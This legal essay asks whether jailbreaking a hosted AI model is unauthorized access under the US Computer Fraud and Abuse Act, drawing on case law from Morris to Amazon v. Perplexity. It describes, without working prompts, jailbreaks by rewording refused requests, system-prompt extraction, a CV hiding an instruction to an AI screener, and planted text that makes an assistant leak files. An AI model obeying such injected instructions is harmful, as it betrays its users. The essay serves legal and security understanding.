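# Should jailbreaking a deployed AI model count as unauthorized access?

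## What a jailbreak is and what the hacking statute forbids

Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic run large AI models on their own servers and let the public use them over the internet. Each company (the provider) tries to stop its model from giving certain answers, such as working instructions for breaking into a computer network. Users often get these answers anyway by rewording the request. A jailbreak is a prompt, or a series of prompts, written for that purpose.

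The main United States law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), and its core offence is unauthorized access to a computer. Some lawyers think jailbreaking fits this offence, some think it never does, and some would count only certain jailbreaks. If it does fit, a federal prosecutor can charge the user, and the provider may be able to sue the user under the same statute. It may also affect who pays when a jailbroken model helps someone hurt a third person, because the provider could argue that the user's crime, rather than its own weak safeguards, caused the harm.

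*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, recounts how jailbreaks became a problem for governments in June 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a restricted version of a model with strong hacking abilities, and within days officials heard that researchers at Amazon and other companies had jailbroken it. The Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic responded by cutting off all public access. The company described the flaw as a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak", and its severity remained in dispute. Anthropic later brought the model back. The government used export control law to restrict the model's availability, whereas a hacking case would be against the person who typed the prompt.

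### How a prompt becomes an answer

A user types text into a web page, or a program sends the text directly to the provider's servers. Software on the servers usually puts other text in front of it and feeds the combined sequence to the model. The model calculates which token (a word or piece of a word) is likely to come next, adds it to the sequence, and repeats this until the answer is complete. The server then sends the answer back.

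A language model receives the provider's rules and the user's request as the same kind of input, and nothing separates commands from material to work on. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article by David C from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts this with a database, where programmers can write a query so that the software never treats a user's entry as a command. David C doubts that anyone will find a complete fix for language models.

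Providers therefore rely on guardrails, technical measures meant to stop unwanted output. They come in three kinds, and most large services combine them.

One guardrail is a filter, often called a classifier, which is a separate AI system that reads the prompt, the answer or both and can block the exchange. Anthropic's post on Fable 5's safeguards describes classifiers that sort cybersecurity requests into four groups, from prohibited uses such as ransomware to benign ones such as debugging. The company deliberately has these filters block a "safety margin" of requests it would prefer to allow, because a wide margin catches more of the dangerous ones. This complicates any legal rule about getting around guardrails. A network administrator whose harmless question is blocked, and who rewords it until it goes through, has got past the filter without obtaining anything the provider wanted to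 withhold. A court would have to decide whether the filter or its purpose sets the limit of authorized access.

The system prompt consists of instructions that a service's operator places before the user's text, usually out of the user's sight. The operator may be the model's provider or another business building on the model. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, gives the example of an instruction to act as a helpful and concise financial assistant. A system prompt can also list subjects for the model to avoid, but it is only text, in the same sequence as what the user writes next.

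Developers also train models to refuse some requests. After a model has learned from a huge body of text, they train it further on example answers and human ratings to make refusals likely where they want them. This produces a tendency to refuse that is spread through the model's numerical parameters. The training does not add a list of forbidden answers or a step where the software checks who is asking. CNAS explains that training can only approximate the boundary between requests to refuse and requests to answer, so it leaves errors that someone can find.

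The difficulty of finding jailbreaks changes quickly. In January 2026, according to CNAS, testers of Anthropic's defences found no universal jailbreak (one that works across many different requests) in more than 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, though they found narrower ones. In April, the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

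NIST classes a jailbreak as a "direct prompting attack", meaning that the attacker is the system's main user and only sends it queries. The jailbreaker has the same kind of account, input box and connection as every other customer, and differs from them only in what they type. They don't steal a password or run their own program on the server, and the answer comes back in the usual way.

A jailbreaker may only type text, which is a good reason to doubt that a jailbreak is a break-in, but it doesn't settle the matter. In an SQL injection, a decades-old attack on databases, the intruder may also only type text into a field on a public web page. As David C notes, that text can be enough to extract or change the whole database behind the page, and nobody excuses the attack because it was done by typing. The harder question is whether the text gives access to someone's stored records or produces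 a newly written answer.

Prompt injection is input that makes a model follow instructions its operator or user did not intend. In the form most relevant here, a third party writes that input. David C's example is a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's AI system to approve the candidate. The applicant has no account on that system and never uses it. The recruiter's own software brings the instruction into the system, and the recruiter gets a corrupted result. NIST calls this indirect prompt injection and observes that the main user is often the victim, whereas in a jailbreak the main user is the one who carries it out.

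Legal writing does not always distinguish jailbreaking from prompt injection. *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime* (Kilovaty, 2024) uses "prompt injection" for what most engineers would call jailbreaking, and *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?* (Siva Kumar, Albert and Penney) examines several types of prompt injection under the statute. The distinction matters because a good argument for punishing someone who hijacks a stranger's assistant may not justify punishing a customer who gets a chatbot to write a rude poem.

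### The offence of unauthorized access

Congress passed the first version of the CFAA in 1984, a year after the film *WarGames* showed a teenager wandering into a military computer, and has widened it many times since. The word "hacking" appears nowhere in it. The provision closest to jailbreaking is § 1030(a)(2). In the text printed in govinfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, a person commits this offence by doing three things:

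1. intentionally accessing a computer;
2. doing so "without authorization", or in a way that "exceeds authorized access";
3. thereby obtaining information from a "protected computer" (or certain financial or government records).

Most elements of the offense are easy to prove. *Cybercrime and the Law* (Berris, 2023), a primer for Congress, explains each of them. Courts read "protected computer" to include any computer with an internet connection, so a provider's servers qualify. Obtaining information includes merely reading it on a screen. The prosecution must prove that the defendant meant to gain unauthorized access, but not that they meant to steal, defraud or do anything in particular with what they found. Someone who writes a prompt to get past a refusal would have trouble arguing that they did so by accident.

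The main question is therefore whether the access was authorized. The statute does not define "without authorization". It defines exceeding authorized access as entering a computer with permission and then using that access "to obtain or alter information in the computer" that one "is not entitled so to obtain or alter". The Supreme Court narrowed that phrase in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), comparing the limits on access to gates that are either up or down. A paying customer clearly has permission to send prompts to the model. The dispute is over whether a refusal closes off part of the computer to that customer or is just one of the computer's possible outputs.

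A smaller question is whether a model's answer counts as "information in the computer", since the model composes it on request, whereas a stored file is already there. Kilovaty argues that this difference matters little to whether the user has obtained information, which is plausible because courts accept merely reading information as obtaining it. The argument is harder to square with the definition of exceeding authorized access, which seems to have been written for stored material.

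### Damage

A separate provision, § 1030(a)(5), covers damage. Its main branch applies to anyone who knowingly sends a "program, information, code, or command" and thereby intentionally causes damage without authorization. Two lesser branches apply to damage that results from access without authorization, even if the intruder didn't intend it. Neither includes exceeding authorized access, so on their wording they apply to outsiders and not to customers who exceed the access they were given.

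Damage means "any impairment to the integrity or availability" of data, programs, systems or information. *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues, 2020) considers a customer who sends a hosted image-recognition model queries designed to fool it. It concludes that this causes no damage, because the queries don't destroy, corrupt or delete anything. A chatbot that gives a forbidden answer looks much the same, because the model is unchanged for the next customer.

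Berris, however, describes damage as including cases where a hacker makes a computer behave contrary to its owner's intentions, and cites a similar 2015 New York ruling. Read literally, that description would cover every successful jailbreak, along with any trick that gets an unintended response from a website. A court probably wouldn't go that far when the system still works normally for everyone.

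### Penalties and private lawsuits

A first offence under § 1030(a)(2) is normally a misdemeanor, with a maximum of one year in prison. It becomes a felony, with a maximum of five years, if the offender acted for commercial advantage or private gain, acted to further another crime or tort, or obtained information worth more than $5,000. An offender with an earlier CFAA conviction faces up to ten years. If jailbreaking were an offence, someone who did it to prepare a fraud would commit a felony even the first time. Kilovaty concedes that nobody knows how courts would value a jailbreak's output, since the $5,000 threshold depends on what the information is worth and not on how dangerous it is.

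The statute also punishes attempts, so if a successful jailbreak of a given kind is a crime, a deliberate attempt that the model refuses is ordinarily a crime too.

Intentional damage carries up to one year in prison for a first offence, but up to ten if it causes one of several listed harms. These include losses of at least $5,000 within a year, physical injury, and a threat to public health or safety. The maximum rises to twenty years if the offender knowingly or recklessly causes serious bodily injury, and to life if they cause death.

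Under § 1030(g), anyone who suffers "damage or loss" from a violation may also sue the violator for compensation and a court order, within two years of the act or of discovering the damage. The case must involve one of five listed harms, and for a business the usual one is a loss of at least $5,000 in a one-year period. The felony rule also uses a $5,000 figure, but it refers to the value of the information rather than the victim's loss.

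Loss includes the reasonable cost of responding to an offence and assessing the damage. According to Berris, some courts count those costs even if the service was not interrupted, while others count only losses caused by an interruption. In the first group of courts, a provider could probably reach $5,000 in losses with a few days of engineers' time spent investigating and patching. In the second group, it might never reach that amount, because a jailbreak rarely interrupts service.

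### Four cases

Four invented cases separate acts that the word "jailbreak" tends to blur.

Case 1 is the plain jailbreak. An account holder asks a question, the model refuses, and the account holder rewords the question until the model answers. The answer appears in that person's own account and contains no one else's data.

In Case 2 an account holder gets the model to print its system prompt, which existed before the conversation and which the operator had kept hidden. NIST notes that operators may regard such prompts as commercial secrets, but Anthropic publishes its own and does not try to stop users from extracting them.

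In Case 3, someone gets in with a stolen access key or under a false identity, and may then use the model without jailbreaking it. Tom's Hardware reports a similar incident in April 2026, when outsiders used information from a data breach to reach Mythos, the restricted Anthropic model behind Fable 5. Using a stolen key is an easy case of access without authorization, but giving a false name on an open sign-up form is a harder one, for reasons discussed below.

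In Case 4, someone plants text in an email or on a web page, and another person's AI assistant reads it and hands over that person's private files. The attacker never logs in to anything. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, views a person, not an AI agent, as the one doing the "accessing", according to Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026), so the assistant cannot be the offender. If the text made the assistant delete or alter the files, the damage provision would also be relevant.

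### Crime, contract and compensation

People who ask whether jailbreaking is "illegal" may be asking whether it is a crime, whether it breaks a contract, or who pays if the output hurts someone.

Whether a jailbreak is a crime depends on the elements above, which a prosecutor must prove beyond a reasonable doubt. Berris points out that most published rulings on the CFAA come from civil suits, and that courts give the statute's words the same meaning in civil and criminal cases. If a company persuades a judge to treat a rival's prompts as unauthorized access, the ruling therefore also helps define what counts as a crime for everyone else.

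Whether the user broke a contract depends on the terms they agreed to. If the terms of service forbid bypassing safeguards, the user in Case 1 has broken them, and the provider can close the account or perhaps claim damages. Siva Kumar and colleagues used sample terms, modelled on Google's, that banned reverse engineering and scraping but not fooling the model. They found that a user who only fooled the model had not breached those terms.

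The Department of Justice's *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* guidance, last updated in May 2022, bars prosecutors from charging someone with exceeding authorized access solely for violating the terms of a service open to the public. They must show that code or configuration divides the computer into areas, such as files or user accounts, and that the defendant entered an area that was wholly off limits to them. Opening another customer's account would meet this test, but signing up under a pseudonym against the site's rules would not, which is why the false identity in Case 3 is a much weaker basis for a charge than the stolen key. Defendants cannot enforce the guidance in court, and it does not stop a company from bringing its own suit.

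Injured people mostly have to seek compensation outside the CFAA. Someone hurt by a jailbroken model's output may want to sue the provider for building weak guardrails, but § 1030(g) expressly bars CFAA claims for negligent software design. They would have to rely on tort law, the general law of compensation for injury. Suppose a subscriber jailbreaks a model to get malicious code and uses it to empty a stranger's bank account. Emptying the account is a crime whether or not the prompt itself was illegal, and the subscriber may also have broken the provider's terms. Whether the provider owes the stranger compensation would depend on how careful it had been and whether the subscriber's crime relieves it of responsibility.

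## How courts have read "access" and "authorization"

The CFAA does not define "access" or "authorization", so judges have had to work out what they mean. Most of the leading rulings come from federal appeals courts, each of which binds only the lower federal courts in its own region. The Ninth Circuit matters most for AI because it covers California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters. The Supreme Court first examined the statute closely in *Van Buren* in 2021, and that ruling binds every court in the country.

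### The Morris worm

In 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student in computer science at Cornell, wrote a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another, to show how weak network security was. He wanted it to spread widely without slowing computers down, so it checked whether a machine already had a copy before installing itself. Morris worried that programmers would defeat this check by making their machines falsely answer "yes", so he had the worm install another copy every seventh time it got that answer. This was far too often, and computers at universities, military sites and medical research centres crashed. Dealing with the worm cost each site between $200 and more than $53,000, according to the Second Circuit's *United States v. Morris* (1991). A jury convicted Morris, and the judge sentenced him to probation, community service and a fine.

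Morris was convicted under a provision that covered access "without authorization" that caused a loss, but did not cover exceeding authorized access. On appeal, he argued that he had at most exceeded his authorized access. He had permission to use computers at Cornell, Harvard and Berkeley, and from those he was allowed to send email to other machines on the network and look up information about their users with a program called finger.

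The appeals court disagreed. The worm exploited mistakes in the mail and finger programs that gave Morris a special route into other people's computers. He had not used the programs "in any way related to their intended function", such as sending mail or looking someone up. Lawyers call this the intended-function test. On its own it would be very broad, because people often use software in ways its makers never intended.

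The worm in *Morris* exploited bugs, but it also guessed passwords and ran on machines where Morris had no account or other permission. The Second Circuit treated those facts as further support for the verdict. It also accepted that some uses of mail or finger might fall in a "nebulous area" between having no authorization and exceeding it. The ruling is therefore good authority that someone who exploits a bug to run a program on a stranger's computer lacks authorization, but much weaker authority on a customer who has an account on the machine, runs nothing there, and gets an answer the owner didn't want to give.

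Morris also argued that the trial judge should have defined "authorization" for the jury. The court saw no need, because the word was "of common usage, without any technical or ambiguous meaning", but judges have since disagreed about what it means.

### Workplace rules and *Nosal*

Many later cases involved employees who used their own passwords for purposes their employers had banned. In the best-known one, as summarised by the law firm Brooks Pierce, David Nosal left the executive search firm Korn/Ferry and persuaded some former colleagues to help him start a competitor. They logged in with their own credentials and downloaded names and contact details from a confidential database. They had permission to use the database, but company policy forbade them to disclose its contents. Prosecutors charged Nosal under the CFAA's fraud provision, § 1030(a)(4), which also contains the phrase "exceeds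 authorized access".

In 2012 the Ninth Circuit, sitting en banc (with more judges than usual), ruled for Nosal on those charges by nine votes to two. According to WilmerHale's *En Banc Ninth Circuit's Nosal Decision Restricts Computer Fraud and Abuse Act's* (2012), Chief Judge Alex Kozinski reasoned that a person exceeds authorized access by breaking a restriction on access to information, but not by breaking a restriction on its use. An employee who is allowed to open a file does not commit this offence by opening it, even for a fraudulent purpose.

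Kozinski thought this reading fitted the statute's text and its main purpose of targeting hackers. He worried that the alternative would let employers and websites create federal crimes by rewriting their policies. His examples included employees who play games at work and people who falsely describe themselves as tall and handsome on a dating site that forbids inaccurate profiles. He also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts are supposed to read ambiguous criminal statutes in the defendant's favour.

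In a second ruling in 2016, usually called *Nosal II*, the Ninth Circuit upheld Nosal's conviction for what his former colleagues did after they too left Korn/Ferry. The company had cancelled their log-ins, but they went back into the database with a password that a current employee had agreed to share. Korn/Ferry had withdrawn their permission to enter, and an employee with a valid password could not restore it. The person who used the stolen key in Case 3 is in a worse position, because nobody agreed to share the key.

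### *Facebook v. Power Ventures*

A week after *Nosal II*, the same court decided a case about Power Ventures, a company that ran a website where people could see their contacts from several social networks in one place. Facebook users willingly gave Power their log-in details, which it used in 2008 to collect their data and send their friends invitations promoting the site. Facebook sent Power a cease-and-desist letter and blocked the internet address it was using, but Power switched to other addresses and continued.

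The court ruled against Power, but only for what it did after it received the letter. Until then, Power could reasonably have believed that its users' consent was enough. According to the legal news site Mondaq's summary of the holding, a platform may revoke a third party's access even where users have voluntarily shared their credentials, and continuing after a cease-and-desist letter is then access without authorization. Judge Susan Graber gave the example of someone who borrows a friend's key to a safe deposit box and takes a shotgun into the bank. The bank can throw him out, and his friend's permission doesn't entitle him to return.

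The court also said that breaking a website's terms of use does not by itself violate the CFAA. Nor does getting around a block on an IP address, because the blocked person may never learn of the block, or may think the site was aiming at someone else who shares the address. Facebook won because it had told Power directly, in writing, to stay out, so a letter counted for more than a technical barrier, even though one might expect the reverse from a law about hacking.

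### *Van Buren* and the gates test

Nathan Van Buren was a police sergeant in Georgia with a valid log-in to a law enforcement database of licence plates. An acquaintance who was working with the FBI offered him about $5,000 to look up a woman's plate, supposedly to check that she wasn't an undercover officer. Van Buren ran the search, and a jury convicted him under § 1030(a)(2).

Van Buren's department allowed him to use the database only for police work, so he had clearly broken its policy. Appeals courts disagreed on whether such a violation was a federal crime. The Congressional Research Service's note *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) lists the First, Fifth, Seventh and Eleventh Circuits among the courts that treated access for a forbidden purpose as a crime, while the Second, Fourth and Ninth did not.

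The Supreme Court sided with the second group by six votes to three. Justice Amy Coney Barrett's majority opinion depends largely on the meaning of the word "so" in the statute, under which a person exceeds authorized access by obtaining information that they are "not entitled so to obtain". The government argued that "so" referred to the circumstances of the search, which meant that Van Buren, who could look up plates for police work, was not entitled to look them up for cash. Van Buren argued that "so" referred only to the method already mentioned in the definition, which is using a computer that one has permission to access. Barrett agreed. Under her reading, someone who is allowed to open Folder Y doesn't violate the statute by opening it for a prohibited purpose, but may violate it by taking information from Folder X, which is closed to them.

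Barrett supported this with the meaning of "access" among computer specialists, which is to enter a computer system itself or a particular part of it, such as a file, folder or database. On this reading, according to SCOTUSblog, a site that covers the Supreme Court, "without authorization" protects the computer from outsiders, and "exceeds authorized access" protects certain information inside it from people who have permission to be there. Barrett called both halves of the offence a "gates-up-or-down inquiry", because a person either can or cannot enter the system, or a given area within it.

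She also reasoned that the CFAA's definitions of "damage" and "loss" concern technological harms, such as corrupted files, and are a poor fit for the misuse of information that someone was free to look up. She thought the government's reading would also turn millions of people into criminals for things like sending a personal email from a work computer.

Justice Clarence Thomas, joined in dissent by Chief Justice John Roberts and Justice Samuel Alito, thought that entitlement always depends on circumstances. A valet may drive a customer's car to park it, but not for a joyride. Likewise, in property law, someone allowed onto land for one purpose can become a trespasser by using it for another. A provider that allows prompts for some purposes and forbids them for others would have a good argument under Thomas's reading of the statute, but the majority rejected that reading.

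### Limits in code and limits in contracts

In footnote eight of Justice Barrett's opinion in Van Buren v. United States, the Supreme Court said it did not need to decide whether authorization depends only on code-based limits or also on "limits contained in contracts or policies". A code-based limit is one that technology enforces, such as a password. A contract-based limit exists only in words, such as terms of service or an employer's handbook.

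Orin Kerr, a law professor whose work Barrett cited five times, had urged the Court to adopt a code-based test. He told the ABA Journal that a violator must now "bypass a gate that is down" (*Supreme Court takes a byte out of computer crime law*), but the Court left open whether a contract could also bar access.

The Congressional Research Service describes several ways to read the footnote. One is that written rules can put an area of a computer off limits but cannot restrict why someone uses an area that is open to them. Under this reading, an employee who plays solitaire on a work computer meant only for business would be safe, but one who plays it after being told never to open the "games" folder might be committing a crime, even if the folder had no password. The Court seems unlikely to have wanted this result, given its worry about criminalising ordinary behaviour, and other passages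 in the opinion suggest that the statute requires something like trespassing into a system.

Another reading is that the test is mostly technological, but written permissions can affect how a court sees the technology. If a company publishes the password to a page and invites people to use it, the password no longer legally keeps anyone out. The court might also have included the footnote to leave room for earlier rulings like *Power Ventures*, in which a cease-and-desist letter ended someone's authorization.

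Barrett's next footnote favours a code-based reading. It discusses the CFAA's separate ban on trafficking in passwords, which Barrett took to involve a specific type of authorization called authentication, where the question is whether a user's credentials let them through. On that model, a gate checks who someone is. However, the footnote is only supporting reasoning and doesn't settle the question that the Court had just declined to answer.

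If violating terms of service were enough to make access unauthorized, a website owner could decide what counts as a federal crime on its own site, which worried Kozinski in *Nosal*. A company can also change its terms in an afternoon, and most customers will never read them. A code-based rule gives people better warning, since they usually have to do something deliberate to get past a technical barrier. But it gives less protection to owners who have stated a clear rule and have no practical way to enforce it with technology.

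The presence of code does not settle every case either. An online archive might use software to stop each visitor after ten downloads a day. The limit is in code, but every visitor may enter the archive and read any file in it, so the software arguably restricts how much they use the archive rather than whether they can enter. *Van Buren* does not resolve this question, because the licence plate database had no technical feature designed to detect improper searches.

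### *hiQ v. LinkedIn* and public websites

Shortly after *Van Buren*, the Supreme Court told the Ninth Circuit to reconsider a case about web scraping, the automated copying of data from websites. hiQ Labs had scraped profiles that LinkedIn members had made public, and used them to sell employers predictions about which workers were likely to leave. In 2017 LinkedIn sent hiQ a cease-and-desist letter and said it had technical measures to keep hiQ's software out. hiQ sued and won a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that stopped LinkedIn from blocking it while the case was under way.

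The Ninth Circuit upheld the injunction in 2019 and again in April 2022, after reconsidering the case in light of *Van Buren*. It reasoned that a person can act "without authorization" only where access normally requires authorization. Anyone with a web browser could read the profiles, so access required no authorization, and LinkedIn could not change that by sending a letter. The court distinguished *Power Ventures* because Facebook had kept the data in that case behind a log-in page.

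A cease-and-desist letter can therefore revoke someone's authorization to use a password-protected service, but probably not to view a page that is open to the public. Most AI services ask users to create an account, which makes them more like Facebook than like LinkedIn's public pages, although some chatbots also answer people who haven't logged in. Signing up is often free and quick, and the court in *hiQ* did not decide whether a log-in that almost anyone can get is a meaningful barrier.

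The court also never finally decided whether the CFAA applied. It had to find only that hiQ had raised serious questions about that. Later in 2022 the trial judge found that the same conduct, though probably not a CFAA violation, had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ settled by accepting a $500,000 judgment against it.

### *Amazon v. Perplexity* and AI assistants

The first appeals court ruling on AI agents and the CFAA came in August 2026. Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a web browser called Comet with an assistant that can browse and buy things for users. Users had the assistant shop through their own password-protected Amazon accounts. Amazon objected that the assistant broke Amazon's terms of service by not identifying itself as an AI agent.

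PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* reports that the complaint alleges Amazon put up a technical barrier against Comet on 19 August 2025, and Perplexity released an update within 24 hours that got around it. Amazon also sent a cease-and-desist letter, and it sued in November. The case looked a lot like *Power Ventures* because users had consented, Amazon had demanded in writing that Perplexity stop, and Perplexity had allegedly evaded a technical block.

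On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal trial court in San Francisco granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity. She found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had violated the CFAA and its Californian equivalent, as quoted in Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that, in her view, the users' permission did not matter because Amazon had not given its own. She ordered Perplexity to keep its agents off Amazon's systems and to destroy the Amazon data they had obtained. The Ninth Circuit put her order on hold during the appeal.

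At the hearing, the appeal judges asked who was accessing Amazon's computers. Judge Eric Tung suggested that perhaps "the user is giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters the computers itself, according to a report carried by the investment site Stockopedia. "Much of this case turns on the proper analogy," he added. Another judge, John Hinderaker, asked whether an AI agent ever has intent.

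On 4 August the panel vacated the injunction. Its reasoning depended on where the data travelled, which Jones Day's *Ninth Circuit Vacates CFAA Injunction Against Perplexity's Comet AI Agent* (2026) describes. The user directs the assistant through a browser on their own computer, and the browser communicates with Amazon's servers. The assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next. On the record before the court, Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's.

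The panel concluded that the user accesses Amazon's computers and Perplexity does not. The offence applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, meaning a person or a company. The court called the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). Amazon had argued that the assistant's acts were Perplexity's own, since Perplexity's servers sent it instructions for navigating the site. According to the law firm ZwillGen, Perplexity had compared the assistant to a browser feature that fills in a customer's address.

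The judges also relied on the rule of lenity because they feared Amazon's theory could expose ordinary users of AI agents to prosecution. They distinguished *Power Ventures* on the ground that the users in this case gained access themselves, through their own computers.

The decision rests on a narrow basis. An assistant whose browser runs on its maker's servers would communicate with Amazon by a different route, and a court might then decide that the maker was the one accessing the site. Eric Goldman, a law professor who added comments to McCarthy's article, expects courts to look closely at how much each company does for its users. He thinks a company that crosses some "undefined and currently invisible line" will be legally responsible for the access.

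The court wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI," and left several questions open. It did not consider whether Perplexity might be liable in tort or rule on whether Amazon could sue the users themselves, although it noted in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate them through its terms of service. Because the judges decided that Perplexity had not accessed anything, they did not need to decide whether access would have been authorized, and so did not rule on whether Amazon's technical barrier was a gate or whether getting around it with a software update would have been a crime.

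On 18 August, Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling weakened owners' power to set terms for "powerful, fast-evolving, and potentially destructive AI agents" (quoted in MLex's *Amazon asks US appeals court to revisit case against Perplexity AI*, 2026). The court denied the request on 10 September (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026), and the case continued before the trial court.

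On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint there. According to Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, the complaint accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. The panel had limited its decision to the record it was given, so new evidence about how Comet works could lead to a different result. Amazon has also changed its approach. Constantin describes both the new complaint and Amazon's decision that same weekend to block Meta's Muse assistant as relying on contract law rather than hacking law.

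### The questions left for jailbreaks

In an ordinary jailbreak, the user types the prompt and is clearly the one accessing the provider's computers, so *Amazon v. Perplexity* gives them no defence on that point. It does complicate Case 4, where an attacker plants text and the victim's own assistant opens the victim's files. If the user is always the one who accesses, the victim seems to be the one accessing those files, and has every right to. A court would need to explain how the attacker, who never connected to the system, accessed it through someone else's tool.

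The dispute in Case 1 is about authorization, and the first question is whether refused output, which is a set of possible answers, can be a "part" of a computer that is closed to some people. The Court in *Van Buren* referred to files, folders and databases, and the licence plate records and Korn/Ferry's contact lists were stored in places of that kind. A refused answer is not stored anywhere, and it would come from the same model that the customer has permission to use.

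The other question is whether a guardrail is a gate. A classifier that blocks a prompt is code, like a password check. But it examines what the user typed, not who the user is, so the same person can get through a moment later by asking for something else. Refusal training is also part of the software, but it only makes refusals likely. A system prompt is a written rule addressed to the model rather than the user. Courts may have to decide whether each of these closes off part of the computer or only restricts what customers do with a service they have already entered. They may also have to decide whether a refusal such as "I can't help with that" gives a user the kind of notice that Facebook's letter gave Power Ventures.

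## The case that jailbreaking is unauthorized access

Ido Kilovaty, a law professor at the University of Arkansas, thinks a guardrail is a gate, and that a user who deliberately gets past one has hacked the provider's computer. He argued this briefly in May 2024 and then in a law review article, *Hacking Generative AI* (Kilovaty, 2025).

Kilovaty argues that every provider decides what its model may produce and builds that decision into code. The test under *Van Buren*, as he reads it, is whether a technological gate keeps a person out of some portion of a computer system. Hackers usually pass such a gate by getting around a log-in screen or exploiting a flaw in the code, and a jailbreaker also exploits a flaw to get something the code was meant to withhold. The model's response is information from a computer, and a carefully built prompt is good evidence that the user meant to get it. If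 this is right, a jailbreak meets every element of § 1030(a)(2).

Kilovaty's theory does not depend on the provider's terms of service. Kozinski worried in *Nosal* that companies could create crimes by rewriting their policies. Under this theory, a company that wrote "do not ask about explosives" in its terms would have no hacking case unless it also built something that blocks the question. This is an advantage of the theory, though a smaller one for system prompts, which an operator can rewrite as easily as a policy page.

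In 2024, Kilovaty called a jailbreak access "without authorization". His 2025 article instead treats it as exceeding authorized access, the other half of the offence. This fits a paying customer better, because the customer has permission to use the service. But someone can exceed authorized access only if part of the computer is closed to them, so Kilovaty has to identify that part.

### Finding the closed area

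Kilovaty argues that the jailbreaker reaches "portions of the AI" that its developers did not authorize. In *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?*, which appeared before the final version of his article, Siva Kumar and colleagues criticise him for not analysing what the "areas" of a language model are. They consider whether a court might treat the input box as one area and the system prompt and the model as others. If it did, a customer who used the input box to extract private training data from the model would have used an open area to get into a closed one.

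They find support for two readings in Barrett's opinion. In one passage, she quotes an earlier ruling about a user "entering an area of the computer" that their permission does not cover. A jailbreaker doesn't seem to enter anything. Siva Kumar and colleagues compare the jailbreaker to a thief who tricks someone behind a closed door into revealing a secret. In another passage, Barrett describes the offence as obtaining information "located in particular areas of the computer" that are off limits, without requiring the person to enter those areas. That wording supports Kilovaty's argument, because a user could break the law using only the input box. The paper concludes that the case for liability is reasonable but not definitive.

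The second reading is plausible, but if the input box were open to customers and the model were closed, every customer would be accessing the model illegally, because every prompt goes to it, even a request for a soup recipe. Kilovaty therefore needs a court to treat certain answers as off limits, rather than an area of the system, and *Van Buren* offers less support for that.

Siva Kumar and colleagues also suggest that courts would find more jailbreaks illegal if they saw a language model as one large database with no separate areas. The opposite seems more likely. Van Buren won because he had permission to use the whole licence plate database.

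### The comparison with SQL injection

Kilovaty illustrates the argument with an analogy to SQL injection. SQL is a language that programs use to query databases. Suppose a shop's website asks for an order number, and its software inserts the customer's exact input into a command that looks up the order. An intruder types a number followed by some SQL. The database receives both as one command and returns every customer's order.

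Kerr (2016), in *Norms of Computer Trespass*, calls SQL injection attacks "unauthorized and illegal". He likens them to the Morris worm, which exploited a mail program, because both use a command in a way it was not intended to be used. He compares this to entering a building through a window or chimney. Kilovaty argues that jailbreaking is similar, because it uses specially written text to make a system do what its code normally prevents. He sees a strong case that if SQL injection is hacking, jailbreaking is too.

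However, the injected text in Kerr's example also gives the attacker access to a private database, when the site meant to show only its public pages. Kerr's general rule for the web is that access is trespass only if it gets around authentication, which he calls a "real barrier" as opposed to a "speed bump". Kilovaty admits that this distinction is hard to apply to AI. A plain jailbreak does not expose anyone's private records or defeat an identity check, so Kerr's view of SQL injection does not by itself make Case 1 a crime.

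In a December 2025 article for the National Cyber Security Centre, David C calls the comparison with database attacks dangerous because developers may expect a similar fix. Databases can use parameterised queries, which keep a user's entry from ever running as a command. Language models have no equivalent, even if developers train them to give some text priority or mark other text as data.

David C was advising security professionals, not interpreting the CFAA, but the point matters legally. SQL injection makes a system treat data as a command, whereas a chatbot's user is supposed to give it commands. Someone who rewords a refused request is still doing what the input box is for, so it's harder to say what boundary they have crossed.

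This reply isn't conclusive. If a shop's programmers forget to use parameterised queries, its website has no working boundary between data and commands either, but anyone who exploits the mistake is still a hacker. It would be odd if a provider lost all protection because nobody knows how to build a better system. The more important difference is that the shop's database contains other people's orders, so a court can tell that the intruder went too far without deciding how the software should have interpreted the text. In Case 1 there are no such records, and the court would have to rely on the provider's opinion of what the model should have refused.

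### Whether a new answer is "information"

An example from ordinary computing gives some support to Kilovaty's view that a model's answer can be information even though the model writes it on request. Suppose a bank's software calculates a customer's credit score only on request. An intruder who broke in and ran the calculation would surely have obtained information, even though the score did not exist beforehand.

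Kilovaty treats the jailbreaker as someone who exceeds their authorized access, which fits a customer's position better than treating them as an outsider but fits the model's output less well. The basic offence covers information obtained "from" a protected computer, which easily includes a newly written answer. But the definition of exceeding authorized access covers information "in" the computer, and Barrett's phrase "located in particular areas" also implies that the information is already there. An answer that the model has yet to compose is not. An outsider who breaks in cannot raise this objection, because the definition does not apply to access without authorization.

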